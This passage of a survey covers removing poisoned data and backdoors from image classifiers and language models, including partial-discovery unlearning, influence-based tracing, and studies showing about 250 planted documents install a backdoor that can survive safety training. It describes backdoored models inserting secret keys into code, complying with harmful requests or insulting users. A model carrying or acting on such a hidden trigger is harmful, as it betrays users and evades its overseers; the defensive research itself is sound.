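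*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports better results with gradient ascent, which it applies to poisoned models that summarise text. The procedure takes at most 50 small steps, with a learning rate a tenth of that used in fine-tuning. Every ten steps it measures summary quality on 500 clean examples, and it returns to the previous saved model if quality has fallen below 95% of the original. The loss in ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1, was under 0.006. Careful stopping can evidently prevent the collapse that Pawelczyk and colleagues saw. But this rule monitors only clean performance, which in the two-weight model is perfect at every value of w₂, so it would never indicate when the poison had gone.

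## Unlearning poison when only part of it has been found

Someone who discovers poison in a training set rarely has the complete list of poisoned examples that Pawelczyk and colleagues gave to every method. A developer might check a random sample of the data by hand, find a few dozen altered pictures and know there must be more. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) defined the task of repairing a model when only some of the corrupted data has been found. They give the method the trained model, the training data and the corrupted examples found so far, which they assume are a random sample of all the corrupted ones.

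The evaluation uses new images with their true labels. It measures corrected accuracy, which is the share of right answers on inputs that the corruption affects, such as pictures containing a trigger, and accuracy on all other inputs. The ideal is a model retrained without any of the corrupted data. Better methods get close to that ideal at a lower discovery rate, which is the share of corrupted examples found. Privacy tests don't matter here because nobody needs to hide that the model trained on the poison. Removing poison should also raise accuracy, whereas removing someone's genuine data usually lowers it a little.

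### Why retraining stops being the standard

A model retrained on a retain set that still contains poison learns the behaviour again, and very little poison is enough. The smallest attack Goel and colleagues tested used only 100 pictures, or 0.2% of CIFAR-10. Their main test used 500 poisoned pictures. An owner who finds 80% of these and retrains from scratch without them still trains on the other 100, so the new model is in about the same state as one hit by the smallest attack.

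An owner with a complete list of the poisoned examples knows how to get the right model, and the difficulty is doing so with little computation. More computing power doesn't help by itself when the list is partial, because the method has to infer the effect of the missing examples from the ones it has. Goel and colleagues call this a statistical problem and cite results in learning theory suggesting that it may be impossible to solve when the found set is small, the data has many dimensions and the corruption is hard to detect. Each of their poisoned pictures consists of 3,072 numbers, and a method gets at most 500 of these pictures in the main test.

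### What happened as the discovery rate fell

The trigger was a white patch of about three pixels in the bottom right corner, or 0.3% of the picture. Every picture with the patch was labeled class zero, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. The second kind of corruption was the label-swapping test from the group's 2022 paper, in which half of the cats are labeled "dog" and half of the dogs "cat". Goel and colleagues ran five methods at discovery rates from 10% to 100%: retraining, fine-tuning of all layers, SCRUB, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) and Bad Teacher, which trains the model to copy a random network on the forget set.

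Retraining had no effect on the trigger until at least 80% of the poison had been identified. It did better on the swapped labels, where accuracy rose steadily as more of the poison was found. SCRUB and fine-tuning, which both train on the contaminated retain set, also did badly against the trigger. Bad Teacher did badly on both tasks, as expected, because it teaches the model to give random answers rather than correct ones.

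Unlike the other methods, SSD removed the trigger with only 10% of the poison identified, or 50 pictures. SSD does no training, so the model can't relearn the trigger from the other 450. It does use the full training data to measure how important each weight normally is, but 450 pictures hardly change an average over 50,000. SSD also lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100.

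SSD had no effect on the swapped classes. It chooses weights by the ratio of their importance to the forget set to their importance to the rest of the data, and Goel and colleagues examined these ratios. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 for the trigger, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels. The network had apparently stored the trigger in a few weights, but spread what it learned from the swapped cat and dog labels over many.

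SCRUB did well in one further test, on medical scans, but only because the task had just two possible labels. SCRUB pushes the model away from the wrong label, and with two labels that is the same as pushing it towards the right one.

### Potion: dampening more weights until the trigger fails

The accuracy SSD loses depends heavily on how aggressively the engineer sets it, and the right setting is hard to identify when only part of the poison has been found. Goel and colleagues chose settings partly by how many forget-set predictions changed. But Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that about a tenth of randomly poisoned pictures really are airplanes, so their label is correct. A method can change the model's answer on those only by making a correct answer wrong. Accuracy on the retain set is also misleading, because it should fall a little when the model stops giving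 the hidden poisoned pictures their false labels.

Potion therefore watches the forget set and stops early:

1. Measure every weight's importance to the forget set and to the full training data. This is the slow part, and it happens once.
2. Dampen only the weights with the most extreme ratios between the two.
3. Count how often the edited model still gives the forget-set pictures their poisoned labels.
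4. If the count is above 20% of its original value, go back to the original weights, widen the set to be dampened slightly and try again.

The search works because a trigger tends to fail suddenly. The model keeps responding to it until the edit reaches the weights the trigger depends on, and then accuracy on the poisoned labels drops sharply. The 20% threshold allows for images that really are airplanes. With a threshold below about 10%, the search began to damage the model, and at 50% or above it could stop before removing the trigger.

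Potion also measures a weight's importance by how much the length n of the network's output vector changes when the weight changes, whereas an earlier variant of SSD used the squared length. The derivative of n² is 2n times the derivative of n, so with the squared length, pictures that produce large outputs count for more, and some weights get extreme scores by accident.

The figures below are averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images and 10% to 100% of them discovered. The middle column is relative to a model retrained without any poison.

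| Method | Poison corrected (%) | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7 | −1.4 |
| SSD | 83.4 | −5.7 |
| Retraining without the found poison | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| No unlearning | 18.2 | 0.0 |

On the smaller network, Potion took about 11 seconds and retraining took 141. Potion corrected 68% of the poison even when given only one poisoned picture, though results varied a lot between runs.

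Potion gave mixed results with less convenient triggers. With a vision transformer and the ten-class Imagenette set, it corrected 97.7% of the poison when the patch moved between corners, but 80.8% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it corrected 70.8% even with the simple patch. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup did not test label swaps, arguing that mislabelled pictures have no common link to unlearn.

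### REM: giving the corruption somewhere else to go

Schoepf and colleagues addressed the omitted cases in 2025 with REM. They first mapped where each existing method works according to the discovery rate and the regularity of the corruption (how much the corrupted examples resemble one another).

Retraining, fine-tuning and SCRUB need a high discovery rate because they train on the retain set, which still contains any poison that hasn't been found. Potion can work at a low discovery rate, but only if the corruption is regular enough to be stored in a few weights. When the forget set consists of random mislabellings, no small group of weights stores them, and Potion keeps dampening weights until it ruins the network. Gradient ascent also does better on regular corruption, probably for the same reason.

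Example-tied dropout, a training scheme from Maini and others (2023), has the opposite weakness. Each training example passes through a shared set of neurons and a few neurons of its own, which the engineer switches off after training. The example's own neurons tend to store a random wrong label, so switching them off removes it. But the shared neurons learn a trigger that appears in hundreds of pictures, because it helps the model fit all of them.

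REM combines these ideas after training. Suppose 1,000 pictures contain a trigger and the owner has found 100.

1. **Expand.** REM adds new, randomly initialised neurons to each layer.
2. **Remove.** It trains the old neurons to stop giving the 100 pictures their poisoned labels. For this it uses negative preference optimization, a gentler relative of gradient ascent that needs no retain set. Some ordinary accuracy goes too.
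3. **Repair and redirect.** It trains the enlarged network on all the training data, including the 900 undiscovered pictures. Every picture passes through all the old neurons and a random selection of the new ones, except that the 100 known pictures share one selection. That selection becomes a channel for the trigger. Meanwhile, the removal loss keeps acting on the old neurons, so that they don't learn it again.
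4. **Discard.** After several rounds of removal and repair, REM deletes the new neurons.

The hidden 900 have their own random selections of new neurons, which overlap only partly with the channel. Presumably the overlap is enough, because if the channel already produces "airplane" when the trigger is present, little error remains to train the old neurons. Undiscovered random mislabellings need a different explanation, since they share nothing with the known ones, but each at least has its own path through the new neurons where the network can store the exception.

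When half of the triggered pictures were known, the old neurons gave the attacker's label 99% of the time at the start and about 10% after five epochs, which is chance level for ten classes.

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on random label swaps, swaps between two classes and a trigger. Each test had 1,000 corrupted pictures and ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%. These are the averages over all 30 combinations for a small network on CIFAR-10:

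| Method | Corrupted pictures labelled correctly (%) | Clean test accuracy (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| Negative preference optimization | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0 | 88.0 | 50.1 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

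The combined score multiplies the two percentages in each run and then averages the results. Potion scores barely higher than doing nothing, but two-thirds of the test consists of label errors, which it was never meant to handle. Gradient ascent has a respectable average but fails badly in whole regions of the map, so the average is a poor guide for someone who knows what kind of corruption they have. REM is the safest choice in the table when the kind of corruption is unknown. It used the same settings throughout, and it also came first with a vision transformer on photographs of house numbers, with a combined score of 73.3 against 67.1 for gradient ascent.

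Most of the 17-point gain over negative preference optimization alone seems to come from alternating removal with repair, rather than from redirection, which Schoepf and colleagues describe as essential. When they replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set and kept the removal loss, the score was still 69.8.

All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers with ten classes. A trigger of a few white pixels is among the easiest backdoors to isolate. None of the attackers in these studies designed the poison with the unlearning method in mind.

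### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

Another approach is to find the rest of the poison, so that the easier methods work again. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with one test picture that the poisoned model gets wrong and looks for the training pictures responsible for the error.

The standard tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how much a training example z contributed to the model's answer on a test example z′ without retraining. Up to sign conventions, which differ between papers, it is

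influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on z also lowers the loss on z′. H corrects for some directions in weight space being much steeper than others. H is too big to invert for a large network, so every practical method approximates it.

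These influence scores are poor at finding poison when used directly. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, a leading approximation called EK-FAC found 67% of the 500 poisoned pictures, but only 2.8% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. Δ-Influence instead measures how the scores change when the test picture is given a random different label and blurred, rotated or recoloured. A poisoned training picture has influence because it links the trigger to the attacker's label, so its score falls sharply when that link is broken. A clean picture's score rises or falls without much pattern. Δ-Influence repeats the test with several alterations and flags only the pictures whose scores fall sharply nearly every time, which removes many of the false alarms.

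Li and colleagues then retrained without the flagged pictures and counted a case as solved if the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. Δ-Influence solved all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, while EK-FAC and activation clustering each solved three. Activation clustering is an older method that splits each class into two groups by the network's internal activations and throws out the smaller group.

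| CIFAR-10 attack | Poison found by Δ-Influence (%) | Flagged pictures that were poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner | 99.1 | 17.6 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 100 | 13.3 |
| Altered pictures with correct labels | 19.4 | 3.3 |

In the patch attack, even Δ-Influence, the most precise detection method, flagged roughly 2,800 images to catch 495 poisoned ones. Losing that many is tolerable with 50,000 training images, whereas activation clustering would have discarded over 20,000. But because most of the forget set is clean, fewer unlearning methods are suitable. Retraining and full fine-tuning still worked well, while SCRUB and SSD removed the poison but reduced accuracy considerably.

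The odd result is in the last row of the table, for Witches' Brew, the targeted poison that none of the methods tested by Pawelczyk and colleagues could remove. Δ-Influence found less than a fifth of the poison, but removing what it found reduced the attack's success to 0%. Removing only the rest left it at 100%. So the discovery rate can be a bad measure of progress. Goel and colleagues assume that the found examples are a random sample, but a method that finds the few that make the attack succeed needs far fewer of them.

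In experiments by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning was enough to remove this attack, which conflicts with the earlier result. Training settings may explain the difference, since Pawelczyk and colleagues limited every method to a tenth of the original compute.

Starting from a known poisoned training picture doesn't always work as well as starting from a wrong answer. With Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, it found 8.4% of the poison and left the attack fully effective.

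### Subtracting the corruption without the training data

The owner of a model may have no access to its training data at all. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume only that the owner knows what kind of corruption to expect and can produce fresh examples of it. Their method, CUTS, first makes the problem worse. It fine-tunes the model on a small set of newly corrupted pictures, so that the weights move from θ to θ_proxy. Then, like the Task Vector method for image generators, it moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

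θ_new = θ − α(θ_proxy − θ)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.8 to 1.0 and α is 1.5, the corrected weight is 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This is based on the idea that learning the corruption is a task like any other, and that in a pretrained network it corresponds roughly to one direction in weight space. To remove a trigger, CUTS uses the smallest α at which the trigger works on at most 1% of the new examples. Random label errors have no trigger to test, so for them CUTS uses the α at which pictures with similar internal representations most often get the same label.

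Mozafari and colleagues tested this mainly on CLIP's image encoder, with new examples equal to 2% of the original training set. They scored trigger removal as accuracy multiplied by the share of triggered pictures on which the attack fails. CUTS averaged 90.3, against 94.5 for a model trained without the poison and 54.5 for Potion. Potion's average is low because it reduced the model to chance accuracy when 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data was poisoned. With 2% poisoned, it kept 98.4% accuracy and cut the attack's success rate to 0.9%.

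CUTS also works on random label errors, which is more surprising because the new examples have nothing in common with the errors the model memorised. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it raised accuracy from 51.9% to 91.8%, compared with 98.4% for a model trained on only the correctly labelled pictures. In CLIP, CUTS recovered on average about 69% of the accuracy lost to label errors, but only 35% in networks that started from random weights. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real labelling mistakes, it gained 2.8 points, while fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled pictures gained 5.2.

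Having to reproduce the corruption is a serious limitation for backdoors. To stamp the trigger onto new pictures, the owner must already know what it is, and attackers try to hide it.

### What carries over to language models

The tests of Potion, REM, Δ-Influence and CUTS all used image classifiers. RELOAD, which Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, comes a little closer to removing poison from language models. It stores the gradient on the full training data at the end of training, and later subtracts the retain set's gradient to recover the forget set's. It takes one step of gradient ascent with the result, resets selected weights and then fine-tunes. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned pictures, RELOAD corrected the model well with only ten of them identified, although it's not obvious why fine-tuning on data that includes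 the other 90 doesn't bring the trigger back. Newatia and colleagues also applied RELOAD to the language model Llama-2-7B, but to make it forget listed fictional authors, with no poison involved.

There is more evidence on tracing poisoned examples, and it is contradictory. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* finds poisoned examples before removing them by gradient ascent. It uses an approximation called DataInf to estimate each fine-tuning example's influence on 1,000 clean documents, then checks the highest-scoring examples for suspicious features, such as a negative summary of a positive text. Between 85% and 92% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Unlearning then restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average, and 78% to 82% when the attacker tried to evade detection. The tests covered nine summarization models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

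But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, found DataInf almost useless for tracing a backdoor. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, and ranked the examples by their influence on a triggered response. In a random ranking, about 5% of the top 250 would be poisoned. On Llama-2-7B, the share was 6.0% with DataInf and 7.2% with the best of the other existing methods.

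The filters probably explain much of the difference. If someone knows what to check for, a filter for toxic or slanted summaries can find poison without much help from the influence scores. A backdoor example may look ordinary apart from the trigger.

Li, Zhao and colleagues got far better results with RepT, a method that leaves the weights out of the comparison. It describes each example by the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first word of the response. It then ranks training examples by how closely these match those of the bad output. In the same test, 99.8% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned. This is strong evidence that a model of that size contains the information needed to find the poison. However, the test favours RepT, since examples that share a trigger are likely to be similar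 in the two features it compares. The study also doesn't try to unlearn the poison it finds.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) studies a harder problem, in which the trigger also occurs in harmless examples and does damage only in certain contexts, so a tracing method has to flag the poison without flagging those examples. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the best way to define the behaviour being traced depended on both the type of corruption and the influence method, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't be sure of choosing well. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) addresses how to trace a malicious completion reported in a code assistant back to the fine-tuning files that caused it. One existing method it describes is to have a language model read the candidate files one at a time, which is feasible for a fine-tuning set but seems impractical for a pretraining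 corpus.

The best controlled evidence for pretraining comes from *Under the Influence*, by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026). They took a fact or a grammatical pattern, trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contain it, and confirmed that only the first had learned it. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the fact or pattern. They used GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. They also cite a study of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a given fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

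Part of the problem may be what the scores measure. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the usual measure, the loss on a test example, picks out training text on the query's general topic. They also report that *Concept Influence* (2026) found the relevant examples more directly by measuring a specific concept inside the model. None of these pretraining studies planted any poison. A defender who used such a ranking as a forget set would probably include a lot of harmless text on the same subject, and SCRUB and SSD lost accuracy on image classifiers when their forget sets contained a lot of harmless data.

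## Removing backdoors from language models

Most tests in which only some of the poison had been discovered used image classifiers trained on about 50,000 pictures. A language model's pretraining data can run to hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it from public web pages that an attacker could edit. The less planted text it takes to install a backdoor, the more thorough the clean-up has to be.

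### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the backdoor's effect by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where an increase of 50 already meant visibly broken text.

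The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, with similar results, so the amount of clean text seems to matter little even when the model's size stays the same.

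Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents of this kind and the developer finds 75% of them. The remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed, so retraining from scratch on the cleaned data could install the backdoor again, at the cost of a second pretraining run. To leave only 100, the developer would have to find 90% of the documents, or 99% if the attacker had planted 10,000. No method for tracing poison to its source has come close to either rate on pretraining data.

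This example is an inference from one kind of backdoor. The threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and a filter that catches the most blatant poisoned documents may leave weaker ones behind. Other behaviours require different numbers. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate of 80%, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number of poisoned documents a developer misses therefore probably matters more than the share found.

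### What later training does to a backdoor

If a developer cannot find all the poisoned data, further training on clean data might still remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They trained copies of the model on three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data until the trigger worked nearly every time. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened slowly and at a different rate in each copy. In one copy it faded quickly at first, but after 3,000 steps it was stronger than in another copy where it had faded more slowly.

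In another run, with the poison near the end of pretraining, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before. Clean training worked better on a backdoor learned during fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on 100,000 harmless examples almost eliminated the effect of a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests.

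Safety training targets bad behaviour directly, but it can leave backdoors in place. The best-known evidence comes from Hubinger and others, who in 2024 fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, such as one that inserted vulnerabilities into code. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses was the most effective treatment, especially in smaller models.

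Those backdoors came from fine-tuning, which left open whether one planted in pretraining would also last. Later in 2024, Zhang, Rando and others poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived safety training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Souly and colleagues then imitated safety training on a small scale, training models with their German backdoors on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, which a real developer might not know.

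*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives more worrying evidence about models that issue computer commands. A backdoor planted in pretraining survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the attack's success rate rose with model size. A test right after pretraining would have missed much of the backdoor's effect, because the trigger worked poorly until the model had learned the chat format. Without the trigger, the finished models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. The success measure favors the attacker by allowing 32 attempts per prompt. The poison also made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 600 times the share for Souly and colleagues' largest model, so it remains uncertain whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive the same training.

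### Training the model to ignore a known trigger

A backdoor is much easier to remove when the developer knows the trigger. The developer can insert the trigger partway through ordinary passages, leave the rest of each passage unchanged, and train on the result with the usual next-token loss. If the trigger makes the model switch to French but the passage continues in English, the model might give the correct next word a probability of only 0.001, which adds 6.9 to the loss. Gradient descent therefore makes large updates against the backdoor while it is active, and stops once the trigger no longer affects the model's predictions. Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples has no such stopping point. The methods that failed on GPT-2 also lacked examples that paired the trigger with correct text, because the attacker had corrupted the training reviews that mentioned "Disney".

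Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this approach on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. They used eight backdoors in four pairs:

- switching to French or to German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- continuing in capitals or in lower case

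Each backdoor had its own trigger of three rare words. Gaperon's developers planted the French and German backdoors during its original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others through continued pretraining. Several models learned one or both of the case backdoors only weakly.

Removal took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. Only 1% of the passages, about 200, contained the trigger, but these were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. Bouger and colleagues also ran a control with the same kind of text but no triggers. This left the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. After removal, scores on three general benchmarks were mostly within about a point of the control's.

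Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found a case where this kind of training failed. They planted three kinds of backdoor in two models with about 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, using two types of trigger for each. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers, removed the insults and refusals almost completely, but the code backdoor still worked 84% to 92% of the time.

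The likely reason is that the training examples were general instructions, whereas the code backdoor acts only on requests for code. The model could learn to ignore the trigger in everyday requests and still respond to it when writing a program. If so, the developer needs to know roughly which kinds of requests the backdoor affects, as well as what triggers it.

### Editing the trigger's effect out of the weights

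Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, uses no gradient training. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers for each token. NEEDLE averages these lists separately over responses to prompts with and without the trigger. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment, gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. The obvious next step is to change the weights so that no layer can add to the total along b.

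Unfortunately, b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, simply removing b raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and changes each output matrix W to

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

The vector u is the part of b that is perpendicular to the refusal directions, so subtracting along u leaves the outputs in those directions unchanged. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix satisfies bᵀW′ = 0, so its outputs have no component along b.

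For example, let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the only refusal direction be (1, 0), and let a layer's output be (1, 2). Simply removing b gives (−0.32, 0.24), which reverses the sign of the refusal part. NEEDLE gives (1, −0.75), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal part at 1. However, NEEDLE changes the other coordinate more than simple removal does. If b were almost parallel to the refusal direction, u would be very short and the change would be very large.

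NEEDLE edits the middle and later layers in order, correcting the small shifts in refusal that earlier edits cause. In the Gemma test, this reduced the rise in harmful responses from 14 points to about 6. The table compares NEEDLE with fine-tuning on the known trigger, showing the percentage of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked, averaged over the two trigger types.

| Model and method | Insult | Refusal | Secret key in code |
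|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 1.5 | 13.5 | 0.0 |

NEEDLE has the better overall average only because of the code backdoor. The comparison on that backdoor is not quite fair, because Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's backdoor direction but general instructions for fine-tuning. NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoor in Qwen, which is to be expected because it protects refusals. Its clearest advantage is that it changed the models' predictions on ordinary prompts much less than fine-tuning did.

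NEEDLE reduced Qwen's harmful responses by an average of 3.7 points across six attacks, but this reduction was due to one attack, for which they fell by 28.5 points. Across the other five, harmful responses rose by about 1 point on average.

### When the trigger acquires a new meaning

Gradient ascent can also leave a model giving a different wrong label when it sees the trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) study text classifiers in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. Raising the loss on the attacker's label lowers that label's score and raises the scores of all the others, whether or not they are correct. If the model used to label every news article containing the trigger "Sports", it may label them all "Business" after ascent. The usual test would miss this failure because it counts only "Sports" answers.

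Their method, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. If p is the model's set of class probabilities for a clean text and q is the set for the same text with the trigger, TICU minimises

(ordinary loss on clean text) + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) + 0.1 · (difference in internal representations) + 0.05 · (squared distance from the original weights)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two KL terms are zero only when the trigger has no effect on the probabilities.

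Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on five models, three datasets and three attacks. They inserted the trigger into texts of every class, measured accuracy on them, and compared it with a retrained model's. TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations. TICU's accuracy was 0.4 points from the retrained model's for Llama-2 on film reviews with a rare sentence structure as the trigger, compared with 12.1 points for the best competitor.

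TICU did less well at stopping the original attack. It beat the best competing method in only 17 of the 45 combinations, measured by how many texts still received the attacker's label. In the worst case, with Mistral and news articles, accuracy on triggered texts was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% after retraining. Some of these failures may come from the step before TICU, in which the researchers estimate the trigger from suspicious clusters that a separate tool finds in the training data.

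### Removing one backdoor can suppress others

Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time and then tested all eight. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did removing the case backdoors. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Most of these effects held in both directions.

In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later, weakened both language backdoors. Removing one backdoor can therefore affect another that was added at a different stage of training.

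The backdoors that produce fixed sentences about Bob and Alice mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, they still worked nearly every time on average. But removing one of them weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism, but they did not test this.

To find out why some removals spread, they compared the changes that each removal makes inside the model. For every attention head and feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately), they measured how far its activation moved during removal, using texts that end with a given trigger. This gives each removal i a list of average shifts d_i(ℓ), one for each component ℓ. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removals i and j is

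CASD = Σ_ℓ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

Suppose a model has three components and the test texts end with the French trigger. Removing the French backdoor shifts the components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0, while removing the German one shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance between the two removals is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Suppose removing the "Bob" backdoor shifts the components by 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Its removal is then 0.9 away from the French removal, so removing "Bob" should be less likely than removing the German backdoor to suppress the French one.

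The experiments fit this pattern. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between CASD and a backdoor's remaining success averaged between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 means the two always rise together. In the Gaperon models, it was about 0.7. The relationship looked like a threshold, with a backdoor continuing to work as the distance shrank and then failing abruptly.

The correlation does not show that similar changes cause the suppression. Once a removal has stopped the French trigger from working, the model's activations on texts with that trigger will look more like those after direct removal. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that push a component in opposite directions can have a distance of zero. Measuring CASD requires texts that contain the trigger, so a developer cannot use it to check for an unknown backdoor.

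### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Bouger and colleagues propose using this spread as protection. A developer would plant known backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, hoping that this would also suppress any that an attacker had planted. Someone who receives a finished model could do the same to it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) had already proposed a similar method, which plants known backdoors in a poisoned model and then trains it to give harmless answers to their triggers.

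Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They started with models whose "unknown" backdoor made them answer harmful requests. They planted a dummy backdoor that did the same thing in response to a known word, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests containing that word. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests with the unknown trigger that Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse.

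| Unknown trigger | Before | After training on refusals without a trigger | After planting and removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The result for the random string is the least surprising, because that model already complied with a third of harmful requests containing the dummy word before the dummy was planted. Its backdoor therefore partly responded to odd words in general. The other two backdoors hardly responded to the dummy word beforehand, but removing the dummy still suppressed them, so the removal did more than teach the model to ignore odd words. However, the comparison does not show whether planting the dummy was necessary, or whether refusals paired with any odd word would have worked as well.

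Results were similar with Qwen and Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 when they applied the method to an already poisoned model. Planting backdoors may also reduce quality in Bouger and colleagues' approach. The larger Qwen3 model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 after the continued pretraining used to backdoor it. They attribute the drop to the text they trained on, but their control cannot confirm this because it started from the same backdoored model.

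The protection probably would not extend to backdoors very different from the planted ones. When the dummy made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues therefore assume that the defender knows what the attacker wanted the model to do. They suggest planting several dummies for different purposes when the defender does not know this, but doing so would take more computing and might reduce the model's quality. The fixed sentences survived in Bouger and colleagues' experiments, which also suggests that planting a few backdoors would not be enough to remove all the others.

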